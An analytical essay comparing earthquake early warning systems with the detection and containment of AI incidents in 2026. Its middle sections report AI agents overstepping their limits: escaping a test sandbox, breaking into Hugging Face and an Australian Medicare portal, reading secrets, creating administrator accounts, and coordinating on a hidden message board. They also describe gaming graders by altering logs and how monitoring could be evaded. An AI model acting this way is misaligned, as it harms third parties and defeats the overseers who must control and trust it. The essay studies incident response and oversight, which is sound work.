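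ShakeAlert's own tests show the same trade-off. McGuire and colleagues ran its software on records of the magnitude 7.1 Kumamoto earthquake of 2016. With alerts at a predicted intensity of IV, some places with intensity VI shaking would have had 20 to 40 seconds of warning. With alerts at intensity V, the longest warnings would have been only about 15 to 20 seconds. But in a magnitude 7 earthquake, the lower threshold extends the alerts to about 300 kilometres instead of 120, which covers roughly six times the area.

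These limits apply to systems that predict shaking from an earthquake's location and magnitude. Another method predicts shaking at one place directly from measurements elsewhere. Minson and colleagues thought it might give earlier warnings of strong shaking, but said nobody had yet measured how much earlier.

### Choosing between missed earthquakes and unnecessary alerts

An early warning system would still make mistakes even if it had an earthquake's final magnitude from the start, because two earthquakes of the same magnitude and at the same distance can shake a site very differently. The shaking is often half or twice the predicted strength.

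In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) examined this problem by simulating 10 million earthquakes. In one case, a user would suffer damage whenever shaking exceeded 20% of *g*. Alerting that user whenever the predicted shaking exceeded the same threshold would miss 72% of the damaging earthquakes.

Most of the missed earthquakes are relatively small or distant ones that shake the user unusually hard. Any one small or distant earthquake is unlikely to do this, but there are so many that they cause most of the damaging shaking. Lowering the alert threshold catches more of them but also produces more unnecessary alerts.

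Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the damage would cost compared with the action that prevents it. Minson and colleagues' formula for the share of losses avoided can be written as *c*(1 − 1/*pr*), where *c* is the share of damaging earthquakes that trigger an alert, *p* is the share of alerts followed by damaging shaking, and *r* is the cost of the damage divided by the cost of acting. The last three columns of the table below apply the formula to their simulation results.

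| Predicted shaking that triggers an alert | Damaging earthquakes caught | Unnecessary alerts, as a share of all alerts | Losses avoided if damage costs 100 times as much as acting | If 5 times | If twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6% of *g* | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% of *g* | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 8.2% of *g* | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |

Getting under a table takes almost no effort, so most people would do best with the lowest threshold. Minson and colleagues give the example of a printer who could spend $200 to stop the presses before an earthquake jammed them and caused $1,000 of damage. The lowest threshold would save the printer only slightly more than the middle one. If the damage would cost only twice as much as preventing it, a user would lose more from unnecessary alerts than the warnings saved.

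The calculation assumes that every alert arrives in time. In practice, a low threshold also gives a longer warning, so the case for it is even stronger for people who lose little by acting.

### ShakeAlert's performance since 2019

ShakeAlert's first major test came in July 2019, when earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in southern California. McGuire and colleagues report that the system gave no significant warning of the first earthquake at the strongly shaken sites where instruments recorded the timing. In the second, about 25 to 30% of places with intensity VI shaking could have received a usable warning of roughly 5 to 10 seconds. No recorded site with shaking of intensity VII or stronger could have received a usable warning, even if alerts had arrived instantly.

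Some of this failure was avoidable. Seismic data arrived late, and the software relied too heavily on EPIC's early estimates even after more data were available. The software could not have reached the correct magnitude for the second earthquake even with timely data. Because of these findings, USGS and its partners spent several years rebuilding the software for large earthquakes.

The results of a later evaluation looked better, but it measured something different. Lux and colleagues found that from October 2019 to September 2023, ShakeAlert detected 95 events that it estimated at magnitude 4.5 or more, and all but one were real earthquakes. The system produced no estimate for four other earthquakes of that size, all at the edge of its coverage area.

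Lux and colleagues classed seven of the 95 as "false" because no earthquake in the official catalogue matched ShakeAlert's location and time closely enough. Six of the seven were real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place. ShakeAlert therefore rarely reported an earthquake that had not happened, but these results don't measure how many people got an alert before strong shaking.

The magnitude 6.4 Ferndale earthquake struck northern California in December 2022. ShakeAlert published its first message 7.5 seconds after the earthquake started, with an estimated magnitude of 5.6. Places with intensity VIII shaking had between 0 and 12 seconds of warning, and those with intensity VII had between 0 and 17. These figures do not subtract delivery time, so a phone that took 5 seconds to receive the message would have given at most 7 seconds of warning at intensity VIII and 12 at intensity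 VII.

McGuire and colleagues tested version 3 of the software, introduced in 2024, on past earthquakes. They concluded that if services sent alerts at a predicted intensity of III or IV, most places with strong shaking could get at least 10 seconds of warning in crustal earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7. This doesn't include the time needed to send data to the processing centres and alerts to phones, which they noted would typically be about 5 seconds. With these delays, people in fewer than half of the strongly shaken places would usually have enough time to take cover.

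The tests also assumed that data arrived without unusual delays, but there were such delays at Ridgecrest. The tests are good evidence that the new software is faster than the old, but weaker evidence of how the whole system would perform in a major earthquake.

### The false alert of 4 December 2025

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when none had occurred. Wireless Emergency Alerts, MyShake and phone operating systems all passed the warning on.

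USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives the preliminary causes. Five stations near the California-Nevada border sent data that the software misidentified as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise.

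ShakeAlert requires readings from several stations to prevent this kind of mistake. But one communications fault affected three stations at once, so one more false reading was enough to reach the minimum of four. Other safeguards in the software also failed to stop the alert.

Waiting for data from more stations would make such mistakes less likely but would also delay every real warning. USGS says it is changing how the software recognises false readings while still requiring alerts to be extremely fast.

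### Android phones in the Turkish earthquakes

Most countries cannot afford a network like ShakeAlert's. Google's alternative uses the motion sensors in Android phones. If many stationary phones in an area start shaking at about the same time, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and size and send alerts to other phones. In California, Oregon and Washington, Android phones receive ShakeAlert messages.

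Google's system was operating when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey on 6 February 2023. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts for it. About 10 million people within 158 kilometres of the epicentre could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Half a million people received the quieter "Be Aware" notification. The earthquake struck at 4:17 in the morning, and only a "Take Action" alert could have woken people whose phones were on Do Not Disturb.

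The phones detected the magnitude 7.8 earthquake, but Google's software estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as a 4.9. When a second large earthquake struck later that day, the software underestimated it too, and Google sent 8,158 "Take Action" alerts.

The limits that Minson and colleagues described cannot explain an error this large. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) ran EPIC on recordings of the first earthquake from Turkish seismic stations. EPIC would have issued an alert after 4.6 seconds with an estimated magnitude of 5.6, which then rose to 6.7. The estimate was still far too low, but high enough to give some places with strong shaking up to 20 seconds of warning. The simulation included realistic delivery times and assumed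 that services sent alerts at a predicted intensity of III or IV.

Phones could also provide useful warning. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports on Earthquake Network, a separate system that relies on people who have installed its app. The 58 seconds in the title is a maximum and does not show how many people got that much warning.

Google changed its software and reran it on the first Turkish earthquake. The new version would have sent 10 million "Take Action" alerts. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what had gone wrong and could have tuned the software to that earthquake, so a large earthquake they have not seen would be a better test.

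The 2025 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara was a new test of early warning, but at magnitude 6.2 it was not a very large earthquake. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's system detected it after 5.3 seconds and alerted over 16 million users. The median warning was 56 seconds and the longest 150 seconds.

These times are for warnings of weak shaking, at intensity III. If that shaking came with the S-waves, someone with 56 seconds of warning was more than 200 kilometres from where the earthquake started and in little danger. Warning times were shorter near the source.

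### Alerts sent, alerts in time and injuries prevented

Officials often report the number of alerts sent because it is easy to count. On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits, in northern California. CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* reported alerts to more than a million people. A USGS scientist quoted by the Associated Press, in a report published by WTOP, put the total across all alerting services at over 4 million.

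Neither figure shows how many people had time to act. According to a state press release, EIN Presswire's *California’s earthquake warning system notified over one million people*, the alerts arrived "before the shaking began", but Governor Gavin Newsom said in the same release that people had received them "when shaking began". The difference matters to someone deciding whether to move away from a window.

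Some alerts went to people who were far from any danger. The initial magnitude estimate was too high, and Palma (2026) reported in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* that phones in Reno received alerts although the epicentre was more than 290 kilometres away. S-waves take over 80 seconds to travel that distance, so people in Reno had plenty of time to respond, though there was little to protect themselves from. People closest to the epicentre probably had no warning.

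On the same day, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela, which has no national warning system. The Associated Press reported that some people received Android alerts seconds or minutes before the shaking. One man in Caracas said he had time to run outside, which suggests the system helped at least one person. But the report doesn't include the number of alerts, so it can't show whether Google has fixed the problem it had in Turkey.

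In Google's user surveys, reported in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), 36% of respondents said they received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% after it. People who answered may differ from those who did not, but the figures suggest that counting every alert as a timely warning would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

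None of these evaluations measured how many injuries the alerts prevented. The Marmara study relied on self-reports and found that people who received an alert were highly likely to take cover or warn others. To estimate injuries prevented, researchers would need to compare people who received a timely alert with people in similar buildings who felt similar shaking without one.

A warning can help people avoid two common causes of injury, trying to move during strong shaking and being hit by falling objects. It does much less for someone in a building that collapses, and many of those who died in the Turkish earthquakes were asleep in buildings that fell on them. If all 10 million people had received Google's loudest alert, some would probably have escaped, but nobody can calculate how many from the number of alerts.

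### Four conditions for a useful warning

Early warning requires sensors that can detect the start of an event and are close enough to do so quickly. ShakeAlert has no sensors on the seabed, so it often needs 10 to 20 seconds to issue its first alert for earthquakes off the US West Coast, compared with 4 to 8 seconds for those on land. The large network of seabed sensors that Japan installed after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake has increased warning times by about 20 seconds, according to the Associated Press. The system must also distinguish an earthquake from a fault in its own equipment, as the false alert of December 2025 showed.

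An earthquake warning has to reach people before the shaking does. Electronic signals travel far faster than seismic waves, but detecting the earthquake, processing the data and delivering the alert take up much of the time gained. A person 20 kilometres from the epicentre may get no warning even if every part of the system works as designed.

To benefit from an alert, people or machines need a cheap action they can complete in a few seconds. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning! New Study Examines Safety Potentials and Limits* (2018) suggests slowing trains, putting down saws or dangerous chemicals and moving away from warehouse shelves. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor can also be quick, but Minson and colleagues cite a cost of more than $250 million, so its operator could not afford one after every alert for weak shaking. People also need to practice because they won't have time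 to read instructions. Metrolink slows its trains in an annual drill, partly so that staff know what to do.

Finally, people who receive alerts must tolerate false alarms, including alerts for real earthquakes that turn out to be harmless. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Palma that she would rather receive an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. Others may start to ignore alerts or turn them off. McGuire and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand this effect well for earthquake warnings.

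ShakeAlert could avoid some unnecessary alerts if alert services raised their magnitude threshold to about 5.5. McGuire and colleagues found that this would lose little warning time when it matters most, because the system's first magnitude estimate in large earthquakes is usually above that level. With a much higher threshold, services would have to wait for the earthquake to grow, and people near the fault would lose seconds they need to take cover.

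## Detecting and containing an AI incident

A break-in by AI agents can last for days, so people may have far longer to respond than they do in an earthquake. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and stayed in its systems for about two days. OpenAI noticed a problem six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

An earthquake warning is useful when the earthquake is detected early, the alert arrives quickly, recipients can do something easy in response, and they tolerate some false alarms. In the AI incidents of 2026, there was often enough time to act and something easy to do, but either nobody was watching or someone saw an alert and let the agents continue.

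### How long developers took to notice

OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept them off the public internet, and disabled some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

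The test itself was part of the cause, because no model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to look for a way around the sandbox.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that contact to 16 July instead, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 20 July, after an alert on its own systems, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while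 dealing with the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

The other well-documented case took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the portal, and the government told the public on 24 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

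Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. They involved three organisations and dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Case | Breach began | Developer noticed | Those affected knew | Public knew | Breach to notice | Breach to public |
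|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 13 July, from their own monitoring | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 8 to 9 days | 5 days from Hugging Face; 10 from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September (email sent) | 24 September | Up to 54 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear | At least 91 days for the earliest |

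The Tom's Hardware article *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the delay from 18 June, the US date of the Medicare breach. The delay was 83 days by Australian dates.

These lags cover only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach because it went back through its records, and a company that never does so will not find such a breach to report. The typical delay could be longer than in these cases.

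### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had an earlier chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, two weeks before it began, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents in the same cyber test. The agents were leaving messages for each other in a shared service that supplied software packages, and using that service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

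Around 26 May, an internal team had also seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and the next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weakness. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered.

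The June alert was like an earthquake early warning, because most of the harm was still to come. Stopping the test would have protected every possible target from those agents, so the responders did not need to predict that Hugging Face would be the target.

Stopping would also have meant only some lost computing time and a delayed test result, so even a small chance of a serious breach would have justified it.

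Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. An investigator would need to know how many similar alerts were harmless to judge how informative this one was. Most of the evidence also comes from the company that made the decision. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the June alert and the response on 19 July. OpenAI does acknowledge that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

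OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the engineers already knew what they were looking for, as Google's did when they reran its software on the Turkish earthquake.

### What an hour would have saved

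Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on a single machine to controlling several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. A response that starts on the next working day would miss an attack like that.

A second burst of activity, this time against OpenAI's own systems, shows how much can happen between an alert and a decision.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
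|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the tests |

The responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin shutting down the tests, and the agents did much of the damage in that time. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If those staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. If the alert on 19 July had triggered this procedure and everyone had followed it, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

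The new rule also requires staff who are unsure about a test to have a reason for letting it continue. In June, they let the test run because they saw no need to stop it.

This will cause many unnecessary pauses. Suppose, for illustration, that each pause costs $20,000 in wasted computing and staff time, and that one alert in 200 would otherwise lead to a breach costing $10 million. The 200 pauses would cost $4 million, so the rule would still be worthwhile. It would break even at one such breach in 500 alerts. The calculation would be very different for a model that hospitals or banks were using, where a sudden shutdown could itself do serious harm.

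Staff also have to keep taking the alerts seriously. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and identify related ones, which is how it noticed the July intrusion. After the attack, it changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

### From an email to a response

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's warning led to no protection until more than five days after it was sent. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. The message arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it also attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware. They found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

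The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening. It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email.

Services Australia had rated the incident as low impact, which was reasonable on the available evidence. But a warning about a more serious incident would have gone to the same inbox. If the agent had still been inside the network on 10 September, it could have continued for five and a half days after OpenAI sent its warning. A phone line staffed at night would have removed much of that delay at very little cost.

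Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining that there had been no notification until 10 September. He also said investigators would ask why the government's systems had not detected the breach in June.

### What a reporting deadline could change

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The decision did not create a duty to report, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals include no start date.

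Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of the year, would require developers to notify the government. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the length of the reporting period is still unclear and companies reporting on time could expect some protection from penalties. The government also plans a regulator that can test models itself and impose large penalties.

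The length of the reporting period matters less than it might seem. Suppose the law had given OpenAI either three or fifteen days to report the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, by which date its security team had recorded the incident.

| Rule | Notice due | Time since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | 12 August | 54 days |
| Within 3 days | 15 August | 57 days |
| Within 15 days | 27 August | 69 days |
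| No deadline (what happened) | 10 September | 83 days |

Even immediate notice would have removed only 29 of the 83 days, because the rest passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery also favors careless developers, because it never starts for a company that never examines its records. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to record what their agents do and to review those records regularly, perhaps within a week of each run.

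In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have met any of these deadlines. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it recognised the connection and published a statement the next day, but by then the attack had been over for a week. Reporting rules mostly help people who might suffer the next incident, because they can repair the same weakness. The reports also give analysts a better record for estimating how often such incidents happen. Someone under attack needs a separate service that calls them within minutes or hours.

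OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September. According to press reports that reached the Australian minister's office, OpenAI would publicly disclose incidents within six business days if they are ready to disclose, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting another organisation go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

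Delaying publication makes sense in such cases, because announcing a weakness before anyone has fixed it could help other attackers. That reason does not apply to privately warning the affected organisation, which should hear first because it is the one that can fix the weakness.

### Containing an incident step by step

A developer that finds its agents where they should not be has to stop them, remove any access they have gained, and keep the damage from spreading. It also has to warn others, preserve enough evidence to find out what happened, and decide when to start again. OpenAI took all these steps after the 19 July alert.

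| Step | OpenAI's response in July 2026 | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Stopped the cyber tests on 19 July and blocked new ones by 20 July | Copies of the model keep running elsewhere |
| Withdraw access | Removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created | Agents have left behind a key that still works |
| Isolate affected systems | Cut the research environment's connections to the internet and rebuilt the compromised cluster | Another shared service offers a way around |
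| Notify | Contacted Hugging Face on 20 July | The warning goes to an inbox that nobody is watching |
| Preserve evidence | Kept files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage | Responders wipe a machine before copying its records |
| Decide when to resume | Set separate conditions for restarting each type of work | The fix covers the last route but not the next one |

Several of these steps have to happen at once. If OpenAI's responders had finished every repair before contacting anyone, they would have taken longer to discover whom the agents had attacked. They were able to identify the victim because the files they had preserved included the stolen Hugging Face credentials.

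Stopping a model also takes longer if nobody has a complete list of where it is running. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the model family behind most of the attack, but it then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. The company is building tools to let responders halt tests company-wide by type of work, agent or task.

Withdrawing access was just as hard. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left in a storage area and used them to regain administrator access. Cancelling the credentials that responders know about is therefore not enough. Hugging Face cancelled the affected credentials, then began replacing many others as a precaution.

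Responders may also need an AI model to understand what happened. Dubach adds up Hugging Face's daily totals in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and finds that the agents took 17,613 actions, far more than a small team could read quickly. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then used an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident.

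### When to resume

OpenAI's early July response failed to keep agents off the public internet. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July, and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

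The responders had repaired the weakness they knew about, but the repair did not change what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the message board and the unauthorised internet route existed. Agents based on it found a new way to leave messages and another weakness in the same service. OpenAI's later analysis found that serious unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating.

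After the attack OpenAI was more cautious, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It has not set a single date for restarting. Before each type of work can resume, it needs a restricted environment, limits on network access, monitoring and review. OpenAI did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests.

A wider pause followed in August, when OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

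Time alone does not make it safe to resume. Japan can end its call for extra caution a week after a Nankai advisory because the raised chance of a great earthquake fades as the days pass, but a flawed model is as dangerous after two weeks in storage as it was on the first day. It matters more what the developer changed during the pause and whether someone tested that change. On 7 July OpenAI had closed one route but had not addressed the behaviour that led agents to look for others.

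### Plans that cover more than one organisation

OpenAI's new procedures deal mainly with its own operations, and could not have made Services Australia read its email sooner. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that this problem is general. He finds that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on prevention and neglect how developers, governments, cloud companies and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed.

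Frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards. Mengesha objects that they treat each type of danger separately and lack procedures for emergencies that combine them, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories. In such an emergency, people from different organisations would be discussing what to do for the first time.

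He attributes the gap to incentives. Suppose a joint emergency exercise would cost a developer $1 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm, of which only $500,000 would fall on the developer. The exercise is worth holding, but the developer loses money by paying for it. Companies may also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment limits their later choices.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write emergency scenarios. Each organisation would file a plan for each relevant scenario, stating what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and update the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.

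The Medicare case shows what such a comparison might reveal. OpenAI's plan might have been to email the affected agency once it had confirmed a breach, and the agency's might have been to check its inbox once a day and assess reports during working hours. Each plan looks adequate by itself, but reading them together would show that an urgent warning sent on a Friday night could go unread until Saturday and unassessed until Monday.

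Mengesha points to similar arrangements in other fields. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard classification of nuclear incidents. A shared scale would have helped in Australia, where officials called the breach "low impact" although it was possibly the first of its kind in the world.

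The proposal is untested, and companies could easily file impressive plans that they never intend to follow. Mengesha suggests making them post a bond that they forfeit if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. He also suggests giving companies with good plans better access to public computing or government contracts. Detailed plans would be useful to an attacker, so he would restrict who can read them. A list of who can switch off which systems, and how to reach those people at night, would be useful even in many emergencies that no panel had imagined.

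He supports his case with experiments in which people could avert a shared disaster by pooling enough money. When they were unsure how much was enough, cooperation collapsed. This suggests that organisations would contribute more if they knew one another's plans, though a laboratory game is weak evidence of how rival companies and governments would behave.

Shared plans are most needed in a loss-of-control emergency, when AI systems act outside anyone's authority and nobody can readily stop them. In July, the models were running in OpenAI's own environment, so OpenAI could end the run without anyone's permission. If a model had copied itself to computers elsewhere, cloud companies would have had to find and shut down the copies, perhaps in several countries, and someone would have needed the authority to ask them to.

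In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model escapes in this way but fails to improve itself further. Officials would not know whether they faced a nuisance or the start of a disaster. He notes that other researchers have developed procedures for loss-of-control emergencies, but says they have not settled how organisations would make credible commitments to one another in advance. Governments could at least decide beforehand who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need, and which hospitals and power companies must be notified because they depend on the same computers.

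### Systems that hide or move too fast

All of this assumes that someone detects the incident and has time to act. Unlike an earthquake fault, a sufficiently capable AI system might prevent both, for example by tampering with the sensors used to detect it. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI has already found that models sometimes tried to conceal cheating from the automatic grader by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. The models stated these intentions openly in their chains of thought. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on, and it found little evidence that models had tried to deceive human reviewers.

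This is more reassuring about the models OpenAI examined than about more capable ones. Investigators can count only the attempts they notice, so the figures would leave out any successful deception. Monitors that read chains of thought depend on models continuing to write down what they are doing. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks even though there was no known attempt to hide it.

Developers can make concealment harder by storing records where agents cannot reach them, and by using several kinds of monitoring that do not share a password or a network. They can also plant false credentials that no legitimate program would use, so that any attempt to use one is a strong sign of trouble. OpenAI says it is adding such tripwires, along with automatic checks that its alarms still work. Monitoring by outsiders also helps, because agents that have disabled their developer's sensors must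 still get past the target's sensors. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July attack before OpenAI did.

Agents' speed is harder to deal with because it may keep increasing, while an earthquake's S-waves will travel no faster in ten years than they do now. The agents needed almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, so a response within an hour would have stopped them early. Agents ten times as fast would need about 78 minutes, and the same response would barely be in time. Agents twenty times as fast would finish in 39 minutes, before the hour allowed for a decision was up.

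At that point an automatic system has to act before people can, as when an earthquake alert slows a train before the driver reacts. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly. Automatic shutdown suits internal tests, where a false alarm does little harm. Shutting down a model that runs part of a hospital is much riskier, unless the hospital can work without the model for a few hours.

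Automatic shutdown and better sensors wouldn't help against a system that could hide completely or disable the shutdown. A developer that suspects a model could do either can't rely on catching it later and has to isolate it before the run begins.

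## Resilience, and when it is a better use of effort than looking for signs

Developers can isolate only the models they suspect, so some harmful events will get past every precaution. The damage then depends on resilience, meaning how well people can absorb the shock, carry on, recover and adapt.

Resilience is the ability to keep working or recover quickly after damage. It is different from strength, redundancy and survival. If an earthquake breaks the water main outside a hospital and surgeons can't operate for a month, the hospital was not very resilient, even if its walls didn't crack, its second generator started when the first failed, and everyone inside survived. A hospital with a weaker building but its own water tank, and staff who had practised moving patients to another site, might have treated more people that month.

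Strength and redundancy usually help, within limits. A wall is strong only up to the force its designer allowed for, and two generators in the same basement will both fail if the basement floods.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes measures that resist a shock, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA. Leaving out such measures makes it easier to compare spending on prevention with spending on recovery.

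### Safe buildings that nobody can use

Building codes aim to save lives, not to keep buildings usable. In Christchurch, New Zealand, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake in February 2011 left the city centre uninhabitable. More than three years later, according to the engineering firm Arup, rebuilding was only just starting, and recovery could easily take a decade or more.

The shaking in Christchurch far exceeded the mapped hazard, so the damage there doesn't clearly show how well modern codes work. But Arup estimates that repairing a code-designed building after an earthquake typically costs 20 to 25% of its value, and thinks few people realise that a building can meet the latest code and still be unusable afterwards.

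A slow recovery can change a city permanently. *Recommended Options for Improving the Built Environment for Post-Earthquake Reoccupancy* (Heintz, Kersting and colleagues, 2021), a report that the US Congress requested, gives the example of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. More than half the population fled or resettled elsewhere. Many never came back, partly because schools and hospitals stayed closed and there was too little safe, affordable housing. Fifteen years later, the city had about 80% of its former population.

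Heintz and colleagues want engineers to design for two stages of recovery. "Reoccupancy" means people can safely re-enter a building to shelter there or protect its contents. "Functional recovery" means the building can again support its basic purpose, though not everything it did before. An office block might reach reoccupancy when inspectors find it safe to enter, and functional recovery when the water, power and enough lifts work for businesses to open.

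Designers would aim for a building to reach each stage within a set time after a given level of shaking. A hospital might be allowed hours, and a warehouse might be allowed months. American codes do not set such targets. *Functional Recovery of Buildings and Lifelines*, a 2025 project page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that engineers have few or no detailed rules for meeting these targets, and gives fiscal year 2027 as the goal for a usable framework.

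Broken pipes, fallen ceilings or a failed electricity supply can each close a building even if its frame is undamaged. Participants in a NIST workshop on recovery times found it hard to set a target for one service because it depends on so many others.

Cost is another difficulty. In Arup's own rating system, a "Gold" building should work again within 30 days of an earthquake, and Arup says meeting that standard adds less than 5% to construction costs. Arup is paid to design buildings, so other estimates would be useful, but its figures are enough for a rough calculation.

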